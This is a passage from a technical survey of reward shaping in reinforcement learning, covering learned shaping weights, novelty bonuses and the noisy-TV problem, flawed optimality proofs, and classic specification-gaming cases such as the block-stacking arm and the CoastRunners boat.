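The main tests used a pole on a cart, with a task reward of −1 for letting the pole fall and a limit of 200 steps. A helpful shaping term gave 0.1 for a push towards the side on which the pole leaned. The term's weights started at 1, and two of the methods raised them to about 1.5 and 1.8. Hu and colleagues then replaced this term with a harmful one that gave −0.1 whenever the lean got smaller. Agents that added the harmful term directly to the task reward performed poorly throughout. Agents with Harutyunyan and colleagues' learned potential also performed poorly, as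 one would expect from the flaw in that method's proof. Hu and colleagues' methods learned negative weights, which turned the penalty into a bonus. With continuous actions, two of these methods kept the pole up for about 180 steps and the third for 130. Agents trained from scratch with these weights learned faster and ended with better policies than agents without shaping.

The harmful term was easier to repair than most harmful terms because reversing its sign was enough to make it useful. A baseline with one weight for all states learned faster than all three methods when the shaping term was entirely helpful or entirely harmful. When the term was helpful for a pole that leaned right and harmful for one that leaned left, the baseline's performance dropped and the state-dependent weights did best. With random shaping rewards between −1 and 1, which give no consistent guidance, the new methods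 still beat the baselines, but with discrete actions they peaked at about 150 steps. An agent without shaping had reached 170 in the original task.

### Combining heuristics with the task reward

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023), by a different team from the one behind UCBVI-Shaped, lets the outer level adjust more. Its method, BARFI, learns a new reward component and state-dependent weights for the task reward and the designer's heuristic. It also learns the discount factor, with a penalty on high values, so the outer level favours rewards with which an agent does well on the task while looking only a short way ahead. This is similar to having a short reward horizon.

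BARFI computes the outer gradient at the end of inner training instead of after one update. Let U(w, θ) be the average policy update. When training has converged, U is zero. If θ then changes slightly, w has to shift until U is zero again, which gives

dw/dθ = −(∂U/∂w)⁻¹ × ∂U/∂θ

The program approximates the inverse because the full matrix would be too large for a neural network. The inner training is also approximate, with 15 policy updates between changes to the reward.

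In one grid, the agent received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a heuristic bonus of 50 for entering the centre. An agent trained on the sum of the two learned to circle around the centre, as the bicycle had circled around its start. BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre, and its agent reached the goal. BARFI also trained a simulated running robot to move forward when the penalty for effort was four times its usual size, whereas agents trained on the plain sum made no progress.

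The comparison with potential-based shaping produced more surprising results. In the cart task, the good heuristic rewarded actions that matched those of a working controller, and the bad one rewarded the opposite actions. In Mountain Car, the task reward was 1 for reaching the top, and the heuristics rewarded either pushing in the direction of motion or moving fast:

| Task and heuristic | BARFI | Plain sum | As a potential |
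|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, good controller | 487.2 | 498.9 | 8.98 |
| Cart, opposite actions | 475.5 | 9.04 | 500 |
| Mountain Car, push with the motion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Mountain Car, high speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to heuristics that depend on actions, which the 1999 theorem does not cover. The good heuristic gives 5 for a matching action and −1 for any other. When it is used as a potential over states and actions, it adds −Φ(s, a) to the return from each step onwards, which is −5 for the right action and +1 for a wrong one. Unless the agent adds Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions, good advice therefore discourages good actions and bad advice encourages them, which explains why the cart results are almost mirror images. These results show the risk of a common shortcut but do not contradict the theorem.

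The speed heuristic in the last row is different because it depends only on the state. Gupta and colleagues also proved a result that could explain this failure. In a policy-gradient method that uses full returns, a potential does not change the average update, because it lowers the return after every action in a state by the same Φ(s). In the two-action example at w = 0, ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so subtracting Φ(s) moves w down half the time and up by the same amount the other half. The potential affects only the noise, which it can reduce or increase. An agent that rarely reaches the top of the hill therefore gets little guidance from it. The comparison has no agent without shaping, so it does not show whether the potential slowed learning or merely failed to speed it up. The proof also does not extend directly to algorithms such as PPO that cut the return short with value estimates,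 which is consistent with the gains from potentials in the lava task.

### A second learner that gives the rewards

The outer level can also be a separate learner. Zheng and colleagues compare their reward network with FeUdal Networks, a 2017 design in which a "manager" sets abstract goals and a "worker" gets rewards for moving towards them, in addition to the task reward. The manager learns to set goals that help the worker earn more task reward. Such designs usually treat the worker as a black box, so they do not need a derivative of its learning rule. They typically do worse on early tasks, while the manager is still learning, and better on later ones. Each learner must also adapt to changes in the other, because the manager's goals affect the worker's rewards and the worker's behaviour affects the manager's results.

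Training a population of agents is another way to avoid the derivative. Hu and colleagues cite a system that did this in the game Quake III, learning how much reward to attach to important events while the agents trained. It reached human-level play in capture-the-flag, but this method needs enough computing power to train many agents at once.

### Cost and noise

BARFI's experiments took 15 to 16 CPU-years, including about three for a small grid. In Hu and colleagues' version that carries forward earlier updates, the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of policy parameters unless the implementation uses computational shortcuts. A designer who trains one agent once might do better to spend the same computation on ordinary training or on a few hand-made alternatives.

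The effort of tuning a reward is easier to justify if the reward can be reused. In one of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, an agent using a reward tuned for a building with a dark room earned 0.0782 per step in a different environment with a strong fan. The agent earned 0.0806 with the reward tuned for the fan and 0.0335 with the task reward alone. Both environments were small grids with the same type of agent, so these results provide little evidence about transfer to a different learner.

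Noise between training runs makes the outer level's choice less reliable. Zheng and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of two settings for each Atari game and plotted the best, but left the original agent at its default settings. If all 24 combinations were no better than the default and each average came from five runs, the best would still be expected to appear better by about 0.87 standard deviations of a single run. Picking the best combination could therefore account for part of the measured improvement. This is less of a concern for the robot experiments because they did not tune the learned reward for each task.

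A designer can check for this by retesting the chosen reward on fresh runs, as Sorg and colleagues did in the corridor experiments. They chose each reward by its results over 10,000 steps and then measured it over 200,000 steps in 200 separate trials.

### Short-sighted gradients and missing rewards

A gradient through a single policy update measures only the immediate effect of a shaping term, but some useful rewards take much longer to help. In a second experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent could open boxes from the start of its life, but food appeared in them only after 10,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 rewards encouraged the agent to open boxes, so it already knew how when the food appeared. A gradient through one update could not have found this reward during the first half of the agent's life, because every policy had a fitness of zero.

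Implicit gradients such as BARFI's account for longer-term effects but depend on inner training coming close to convergence. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) instead defines the outer objective over the agent's entire lifetime, which can contain many episodes and policy updates. The outer level adjusts the reward over many lifetimes on a range of tasks. This can credit early exploration for later success, but each evaluation requires a lifetime of training instead of one update.

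The same problem arises in any task whose reward the agent has not yet found. On the 20-step lock, the measured task return and dJ/dθ are both zero for every value of θ until the agent first opens the lock. The outer level can improve a shaping term once some attempts succeed, but the initial term has to come from the designer's knowledge or from a general incentive to explore.

The outer level also selects shaping terms using R, so any fault in R affects its choices. If it used the evaluators' approval as R, it would keep any shaping term that helped OpenAI's robot fake a grasp sooner. It could correct a bad F in the lock and bicycle examples, where R was sound, but R is its only information about the intended objective.

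### Measured results and exact guarantees

None of the two-level methods above guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same. Bahrpeyma also says it is unresolved how the speed at which a shaping term adapts relates to how stably the agent learns. A high measured return shows that a particular agent did well with a particular reward, but not what another agent, or the same one after longer training, would do.

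If the outer level adjusts the weight on a potential-based shaping term, the guarantee fails when the weight differs between states. Suppose state X has a potential of 0 and state Y a potential of 1, with no discounting. With a weight of 1 in both states, a trip from X to Y and back earns a shaping reward of 1 − 1 = 0. If the weight is 1 in X and 0.5 in Y, the same trip earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the agent can repeat it forever.

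The outer level would have to adjust the potential itself, and Gupta and colleagues' result makes this difficult with the one-update gradient. If the average policy update is the same for every potential, a small change to the potential has no first-order effect on the updated policy. It only affects the noise, and that effect is much harder to measure. A designer could instead compare potentials over complete training runs, freeze the best one and train a new agent with it. The 1999 theorem would then apply fully to the new agent, but this approach would require at least one complete run for every potential tried.

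## Novelty bonuses and the task they can displace (from 2016)

An outer loop cannot improve a shaping term until some attempts earn a task reward. A designer who doesn't know where that reward lies can start with a novelty bonus for rarely visited or poorly predicted states. The bonus needs no information about the goal, so the same formula can be used in a maze or a video game. Language models now get similar bonuses for diverse answers. The bonus is still a shaping term, so an agent that maximises R + F may pursue novelty instead of the task.

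### Counting visits

The oldest kind of bonus depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s:

F = β/√N(s)

The weight β scales the bonus. The square root is there because the error of an average over N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus tracks how uncertain the agent still is about the state. A bonus of β/N fades faster, and an earlier theorem had shown that this is too fast to guarantee near-optimal learning.

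Counts work in a small grid but not in a video game, where the agent sees images and almost never sees the same one twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate that similar images share. They trained a density model, which assigns each image a probability based on the images so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after one more look. If the model were simply counting, ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of images. Solving these two equations for N gives the *pseudo-count*:

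N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If training the model once more on an image raises the image's probability from 2% to 2.97%, the pseudo-count is 2. If the probability rises only to 2.1%, the model had already learned the image well, and the pseudo-count is about 20.

The bonus in the experiments was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the image's pseudo-count. This gave 0.5 for an entirely new image, about 0.05 for a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 for a pseudo-count of 100.

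### Prediction errors

A second kind of bonus is the size of the error a model makes when it predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The error should be large in unfamiliar places and shrink as the model learns.

Predicting every pixel of an image is hard, and most pixels do not matter. If leaves are moving in the wind, the model will never predict them correctly, and the agent could keep earning bonuses by watching them. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore made the predictions about a compressed description φ(s) of the image. To learn φ, a network had to work out from φ(s) and φ(s′) which action the agent had taken between them. Leaves don't help with that, so the network has no reason to include them. The bonus is

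F = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the predicted description, η is a scaling factor, and the double bars denote the length of the difference.

They tested the bonus in a 3D maze with nine rooms and a reward of 1 for finding a vest. When agents started 350 steps from the vest, those with no bonus and those that predicted pixels never found it, while those with the new bonus achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs. In an easier version, 270 steps from the vest, they replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The agent with the new bonus still achieved a perfect score, but the pixel-predicting agent did much worse than it had without the noise. Agents given random numbers in place of the bonus never reached the vest, so the benefit did not come from extra randomness alone.

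The third bonus avoids predicting the future. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, started with a neural network f that has random weights and never learns. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce its output on the images that the agent sees, and the bonus is the remaining error:

F = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The random network's output is meaningless but always the same for the same image, so the second network becomes accurate on familiar images and stays inaccurate on unfamiliar ones. A prediction of the next image can also fail because the next image is partly random. The random-network bonus removes that source of error because its prediction target depends only on the current image.

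### Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers tested both the pseudo-count bonus and the random-network bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and avoids traps in a level of 24 rooms. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, and most published agents before 2016 had scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues' agent reached 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. They had also modified the learning algorithm in a way that helped even without the bonus, so not all of the improvement came from the bonus.

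For two years other methods matched this result without exceeding it. The random-network bonus then raised the average above that of human players:

| Agent | Average score at the end of training |
|---|---|
| PPO with the task reward only | 2,497 |
| PPO with a bonus for errors about the next image | 400 |
| PPO with the random-network bonus | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |

One longer run visited all 24 rooms and passed the first level once. Even agents that trained on the bonus alone, with no game score, found more than half the rooms.

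Go-Explore, a 2019 method that stores promising positions and returns to them before exploring further, has since beaten these scores, averaging more than 43,000 points. The bonuses were also less useful in other games. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison across Atari games in which novelty bonuses did not consistently beat simple random exploration. In the paper's own tests, the random-network bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge but hurt in James Bond, where an agent without the bonus finds the reward.

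How trained agents behave suggests why a bonus can hurt. Burda and colleagues noticed that, once their agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Such moments are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the agent's experience, which may keep their bonus high. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), an agent trained on prediction errors alone learned to sustain longer and longer rallies in Pong while its score stopped improving.

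### The television

A bonus for prediction errors never fades if the target is random. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step. The best prediction, 0.5, always has a squared error of 0.25. With γ = 0.99, an agent that watches forever earns a discounted total of 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25, far more than a single task reward of 1. Multiplying the bonus by 0.01 reduces this total to 0.25. The agent then prefers to collect the task reward and end the episode if the reward is 100 steps away (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), but still prefers the screen if the reward is 200 steps away (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

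Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and the bonus to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1991. His remedy was to reward decreases in prediction error instead of the error itself. A random screen gives no such reward because the predictions never improve, but measuring the improvement takes too much computation for large-scale use.

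Burda and colleagues' large-scale study tested the thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. Agents without a bonus never found the goal, whereas agents with a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The team then added a television to the maze and an action that changed the channel at random, which drastically slowed learning. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

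One of the two bonuses in this test used Pathak and colleagues' compressed description, which is supposed to leave out irrelevant noise. It can leave out noise unrelated to the agent's actions, such as the white noise in the 2017 test. But the picture on a television with a remote control changes when the agent presses the button, so the picture is useful for working out what the agent did.

The problem also occurs in games not designed to demonstrate it. The agent that scored 400 in Montezuma's Revenge ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The simulator sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so at the edge of a room the agent cannot predict whether its next step will take it through the door. That uncertainty kept the bonus high no matter how often the agent crossed.

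Visit counts are safer if the television shows only a few different pictures. With ten channels, each picture has appeared about 100 times after 1,000 changes, and its bonus has fallen to a tenth of its first value. *How to Stay Curious* reports that agents with count-based bonuses reliably avoided the television in small grid worlds. On a screen of white noise, though, every picture is new, so an exact count never rises above 1. Pathak and colleagues make the same objection to counts.

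The random-network bonus has a similar weakness, even though its target contains no randomness. In a test reported in *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried the television with it through a maze and could watch it at any time. The random-network bonus was highest for watching television. Only a version with an added memory module did better than an agent with no bonus, scoring 0.9 against 0.85.

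### When the bonus fades too late

Most bonuses do fade. If one exit gives a task reward of 1 and another a bonus of 2/√N, the second exit stops being the better choice after four visits. R + F approaches R as F disappears, but the distortion may persist because the agent may by then have stopped trying the actions that lead to the task reward.

The earlier policy chooses action A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If A has a task reward of 1, B has a bonus of 2, and the step size is 1, the average update lowers w by p(1 − p), and about 100 updates reduce p from 50% to about 1%. If the bonus then disappears, the updates change direction, and it takes about 100 more updates for p to return to 50%.

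This is a mild case, because the agent still meets the task reward once in a hundred attempts. If the reward instead lay behind ten such choices, and the bonus had reduced the probability of the right action to 1% at each, the agent would find the reward once in 10²⁰ attempts, compared with once in 1,024 for an agent that chooses between two actions at random. Exploration would be far worse than it was at the start, even after the bonus had gone.

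Chen and colleagues describe how this can begin. At the start of training everything is new, so an agent can collect bonuses in any direction. If an empty corridor contains a long row of unvisited places, the agent may learn to follow it and ignore task rewards that were easy to find in the other direction.

A bonus that runs out can also damage behaviour that was already good. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with the bonus alone, then ran it on the third level, where it covered an average distance of 319. After further training on the third level, also with the bonus alone, the average fell to 97.5. The agent could not pass an obstacle and had already seen everything leading up to it, so it had almost no reward left to learn from and its policy slowly degenerated.

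The designer has limited control over when the bonus fades. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the random-network bonus can disappear because the second network learns to imitate the first in general, and that the result also depends on choosing suitable random starting weights.

### A mistaken proof

Malomgré and Simoens (2025) argue in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* that a bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged if it depends only on the state, not on the action. Their own bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching states that resemble an expert's, has this form. They present a proof in an appendix, citing the 1999 theorem of Ng and colleagues.

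The proof correctly splits a policy's value into a task part and a bonus part. The bonus part depends only on how often the policy visits each state, but the policy's actions determine those visits. The bonus part therefore differs from one policy to another and can affect which policy is best, contrary to the proof's conclusion.

Two exits are enough to test the claim. The left exit has a task reward of 1 and no bonus. The right exit has no task reward and a bonus of 2 for being there, whichever action led to it:

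| Policy | Task reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Going left earns 1 more task reward than going right, but 1 less total reward once the bonus is included. Any bonus above 1 reverses the order. The 1999 theorem does not apply to this bonus because it covers rewards equal to the difference between two states' potentials, and this bonus rewards the agent for being in a single state.

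The appendix itself contains a second counterexample, with six states in a row. The first two each give a bonus of 1, and the last, where the attempt ends, gives a total reward of 11 (10 from the task and 1 from the bonus). Malomgré and Simoens warn that an agent may get stuck near the start and present this as a failure to explore. But with γ = 0.99, the discount factor in their experiments, moving between the first two states forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while going straight to the end is worth less than 13. Staying near the start is the optimal policy for R + F, so even perfect exploration would not help.

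The paper's main text adds the condition that the bonus must decay to zero. The final objective is then R, as it is with any shaping term that disappears, whether or not the term depends on actions. The remaining risk, described above, is that the agent has stopped exploring by the time the bonus is gone. The method improved results on several simulated robots, including in tasks with sparse rewards. On one of them, HalfCheetah, the bonus kept the agent close to its starting point.

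### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

The most direct remedy is to train two policies. One maximises the bonus and collects experience, and the other learns from that experience using only the task reward. At the two exits, the explorer goes right and the task policy goes left, as long as the explorer has tried the left exit a few times. *Scheduled auxiliary control*, a 2018 method for robots, works this way with several policies. Each has its own simple reward, such as one for touching or moving an object, and a scheduler decides which policy acts during each part of an attempt. All of them learn from the shared experience, and the designer keeps only the task policy.

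This removes the conflict between the rewards but requires an algorithm that can learn from another policy's actions, such as Q-learning. PPO cannot do this well because it needs recent experience from the policy it is improving. The explorer must also visit the states that the task policy needs to learn from, which it won't do if it spends all its time in front of a television.

*When should agents explore?* (2021) used a version that needs less computation, with one neural network and two sets of value estimates, one for the task reward and one for the random-network bonus. The agent could switch between exploring and pursuing the task during a single attempt. The paper warns that the second set of estimates may itself help learning, because predicting the bonus trains the shared network. If this agent outperforms one without the second set, separate exploration may therefore not be the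 cause.

Separate value estimates do not remove the distortion if the program then adds them together. Burda and colleagues' random-network agent also had two sets of estimates, but it trained a single policy on their sum. The estimates were separate so that the end of a game could be treated differently for each reward. The return for the bonus continued into the next game, so that losing did not cut off all future novelty and make the agent too cautious. The return for the game score stopped at the end of the game, because otherwise the agent could have collected an easy reward near the start, lost on purpose, and repeated this forever.

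### Constraining the mixture

Chen and colleagues keep the mixed reward but add a condition. Among all policies that earn the highest possible task return, the agent should choose the one with the largest bonus. Novelty then only breaks ties. The highest possible task return is unknown, so their method, EIPO, trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as the standard. The mixed policy maximises

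(1 + α)R + F

and the program adjusts α by comparing the two. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, α rises. If it earns more, α falls.

Suppose α starts at 0 in the two-exit example. The mixed policy goes right for a total of 2 and earns no task reward, while the task-only policy goes left and earns 1, so the program raises α. Once α exceeds 1, the left exit is worth more than 2 to the mixed policy, which switches to the left exit, and α stops rising. If neither policy has found the left exit's reward yet, both earn 0, α stays where it is, and the bonus keeps its full influence on exploration, which is the desired behaviour in a game like Montezuma's Revenge.

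The condition holds only approximately in practice. The task-only policy may be far from the best one, and then it is too low a standard. To save data, the program estimates each policy's return partly from the other's experience, which is accurate only while the two behave similarly. Chen and colleagues had to train each policy until it stopped improving before switching to the other, because switching at every update made the results worse.

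Chen and colleagues tested the method on 61 Atari games, using the random-network bonus and a single version of PPO. It performed as well as the agent with the bonus in Montezuma's Revenge and as well as the agent without it in James Bond, and they report consistent gains across the full set. This is the broadest test of any remedy here, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will work on a new task.

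### Repaying the bonus

Another approach gives the agent its bonuses during an attempt and takes them all back at the end. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced a general method for this, called PBIM. If an attempt ends at step T and the agent has received bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on, the shaping reward on the last step is

−(F₀/γᵀ + F₁/γᵀ⁻¹ + … + F_{T−1}/γ)

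Dividing by powers of γ offsets the discounting between each bonus and its later subtraction. The discounted sum of bonuses and subtractions is then zero for every episode, so the bonuses cannot change which policy is best.

This is another form of potential-based shaping. The potential is the agent's running debt, which grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step and returns to zero at the end, as the rule for final states requires. The debt depends on everything the agent has collected so far, so the potential depends on the history of the attempt rather than on the current state.

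The proof assumes only that a bonus does not depend on the agent's future actions. Visit counts and prediction errors meet this condition, but *empowerment*, a bonus for being in states where the agent has a lot of influence over what happens next, does not. In two small tasks, a grid with a locked door and a walk along a cliff, Forbes and colleagues found that PBIM kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training.

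Long attempts are harder to handle because the deduction that cancels a bonus grows with each step. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 2 on the first step requires a deduction of about 5.5 after 100 steps, but about 46,000 after 1,000. The agent also receives each bonus immediately but the deduction only much later. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, a longer account of the method, therefore warns that the agent may at first prefer bonuses to the task and learn false connections between states and rewards that it later has to unlearn. A second version of the method subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that gains and losses largely cancel along the way and the final deduction is smaller.

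A follow-up from the same group, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), uses the agent's own value estimates to correct a bonus where it would change the best action, without waiting until the end of the attempt. The left exit has an estimated task return of 1 and an estimated bonus return of 0, while the right exit has 0 and 2. Subtracting slightly more than 1 from the right exit's bonus makes the left exit better again. The agent can keep the rest of the bonus, whereas PBIM would remove all of it.

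The correction depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. An agent that has never found the reward at the left exit estimates a task return of 0 for both, so the method does not reduce the bonus. As with Chen and colleagues' α, this leaves exploration unchanged while the agent knows nothing about the task. The exact guarantee holds only when the estimates are correct, which for a learning agent happens only at the end of training, if at all.

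### Potentials over what the agent knows

Novelty depends on what the agent has already seen, so a novelty bonus is awkward to describe as a function of the current state. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, solve this by enlarging the state. Their *knowledge state* combines the agent's current state with its entire history of states, actions and rewards. The enlarged problem is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, and a policy for it is a complete learning algorithm because it specifies what to do after every possible history.

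The value of a knowledge state then has two parts. One is the value of the current situation, judged by what the agent believed at the start. The other is the value of information, meaning how much more return the best learner can get because of what it has found out since. Even endless information from a television has no value if none of it leads to a higher return. Searching an empty part of a maze has value because it leaves less of the maze to search. A good novelty bonus approximates the value of information, and the bonuses in this section fail where they measure something else, such as unpredictability.

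To make a bonus safe, Lidayan and colleagues assign a potential φ to histories:

F = γφ(h after the step) − φ(h before the step)

For example, φ could be the number of different states that the agent has visited so far.

They prove two results, the first of which holds exactly. It concerns *meta-learning*, where an outer process searches for a learning algorithm that does well on average across many tasks. Over an algorithm's lifetime, the shaping rewards add up to −φ of the starting history, which is the same for every algorithm, so the best algorithm for R + F is also the best for R. They confirm this with an agent that learned how to choose between slot machines with unknown odds.

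The algorithm that does best on average may not find the best policy in every task. In the paper's example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed where it can eat for a reward of 21. A neighbouring bush is a better source of food in 10% of cases, but going there reduces its reward by 5. If the discount factor is low enough, the algorithm that does best on average never checks the bush, and the shaping term doesn't change that.

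Most designers have one task and an agent whose policy depends only on the current state. The second result covers this case, but only in the limit, and only if the potential never decreases and has an upper bound. The potential must therefore level off at some value B, after which the shaping reward at every step is γB − B, a constant that gives no action an advantage.

In a game with 24 rooms, φ could be the share of rooms seen so far. Each new room raises φ by 1/24, and revisiting old rooms does not change it. Once the agent has seen every room, the shaping term is −0.01 at every step if γ is 0.99. Before then, the shaping term can still lead the agent away from the task, and an agent that stops exploring too early may never recover. The result prevents a policy from being best for R + F but not for R, but it does not ensure that the agent finds the best policy for R.

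The constant is also harmless only if the agent cannot avoid it. Lidayan and colleagues treat training as one continuous lifetime in which each attempt follows the last. If a program instead stopped adding up rewards at the end of each attempt, the agent would have a small incentive to finish early, which is the problem Grześ described for final states.

In the Mountain Car task, a bonus of this form improved exploration without displacing the task. Lidayan and colleagues also show how to convert Pathak and colleagues' bonus so that it resists distraction by the television. A larger system can easily fail to meet the conditions. In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) build a novelty bonus for robots that learn from images, and describe it as preserving the optimal policy in theory. Their potential is the distance between a state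 and the average of the current batch of experience, measured by predicted rewards and next states. Both this average and the networks that measure the distance change throughout training, so the potential can fall as well as rise, and the 1999 theorem for fixed potentials does not cover it.

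## Dense rewards in deep reinforcement learning and how far they shift behaviour (from 2016)

### Several terms, each with a weight

Designers who train neural networks often use no potential at all. They list a few measurable signs of progress, choose a weight for each, and train the agent on the sum:

R + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

For a robot arm, f₁ might measure how close the hand is to an object, f₂ whether the hand holds it, and f₃ how smoothly the arm moves. The 1999 theorem applies to such a sum only if the terms add up to a difference of potentials, which the procedure does not ensure.

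Dense rewards are attractive mainly because they speed up learning. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), which revisits the task of balancing a pole on a cart, agents with a shaping term had found good policies by the 70th attempt. Without it they learned much more slowly on average, and one run never reached the goal in 300 attempts. A weighted sum is also easy to extend, for example by adding a term for smoothness if the robot jerks. A potential cannot make the agent prefer smooth movement in this way, because if a smooth movement and a jerky one are equally good under the task reward, they remain equally good after the potential is added.

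The form of each reward term affects the risk of distorting the objective. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that an agent cannot collect a one-time milestone bonus repeatedly, although the bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. In a task that ends, a bonus at every step is riskier because the agent earns more by delaying the end.

### The block-stacking arm

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm received a reward at every step, depending on how far it had got:

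| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Fingertips close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | Bricks stacked | 1 |

Another version added smooth terms. One rose from 0 to 0.125 as the hand approached the brick, and another rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried the brick towards its place.

With only the reward for stacking, none of the agents learned the task. Adding the grasping reward taught them to grasp, but slowly. Adding the reaching reward as well sped this up, but they still learned nothing beyond grasping. They learned to stack only with the version that included the smooth terms.

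Popov and colleagues also ran into several unexpected failures while designing these terms. Some agents grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Others held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

This can happen even if stacking is the best policy. Suppose the arm holds the brick with 100 steps left. Holding it to the end earns 0.25 × 100 = 25. If stacking takes 20 steps without reward, a success then earns 1 per step for the remaining 80 steps, while a failure earns nothing. Trying is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 25/80 ≈ 31% of the time. If the arm earns 0.5 per step for holding the brick near its place, the success rate must exceed 62.5%. Until the arm is skilled enough to pass the threshold, it earns more by holding on, which gives it no practice at stacking.

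The best-known failure came from a grasping reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. The arm flipped the brick over and collected the reward without grasping it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward depended on the height of the brick's underside, which flipping raises. It presents the case as a badly specified task, but in Popov and colleagues' own account the fault lay in the grasping term, which was separate from the reward for stacking. A potential with the same wrong reference point could still have drawn the arm towards flipping early in training, but it would not have made flipping more rewarding than stacking.

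Popov and colleagues also avoided intermediate rewards by starting attempts at random points along the path of an arm that could already do the task, so that many attempts began close to success. With only the stacking reward, all ten agents learned the whole task within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. This guides the agent without shaping the reward, but it needs a demonstrator or an agent that can already do part of the task.

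### The boat race

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing, so it used the score as the reward.

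The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players. No boat could score as much by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues call the targets a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. That description fits if the task reward is for finishing. But OpenAI added nothing to the game's score. If that score is the task reward, the boat did very well, and the gap is between the task reward and the intended objective, which no shaping theorem covers. The same points can count as the task reward R or the shaping reward F, so a designer has to decide how to judge the agent's final result before asking whether shaping distorted it.

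If the task is to finish the race, a designer can fix this simply by using the number of targets currently knocked down as a potential. The boat then gains reward when it hits a target and loses reward when the target reappears, so circling brings no lasting gain.

### Tuning by trial and error

The boat's reward was ready-made, but most designers adjust their own until the agent behaves well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then tested how this practice affects the rewards.

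The test used a version of Singh and colleagues' hunger-and-thirst grid, in which a thirsty agent cannot eat. Each attempt lasts 200 steps, and the agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step. The score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Each reward function again assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

Booth and colleagues first trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by score. They then repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates. The correlation between the rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. One function gave a reward of −1 in every state except the one with neither hunger nor thirst, where it gave 0.1. Agents trained with it scored about 94,000 over all of training when the discount factor was 0.8 and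 about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

Changing the algorithm had similar effects. One of 107 reward functions written by people scored 232,055 with DDQN, a variant of DQN, and 107 with A2C, a policy-gradient method. These scores exaggerate the contrast because Booth and colleagues had picked out the largest difference. In 30 new runs per algorithm, the function averaged about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C, still a ninefold difference. Noise between runs may also explain part of the low correlations.

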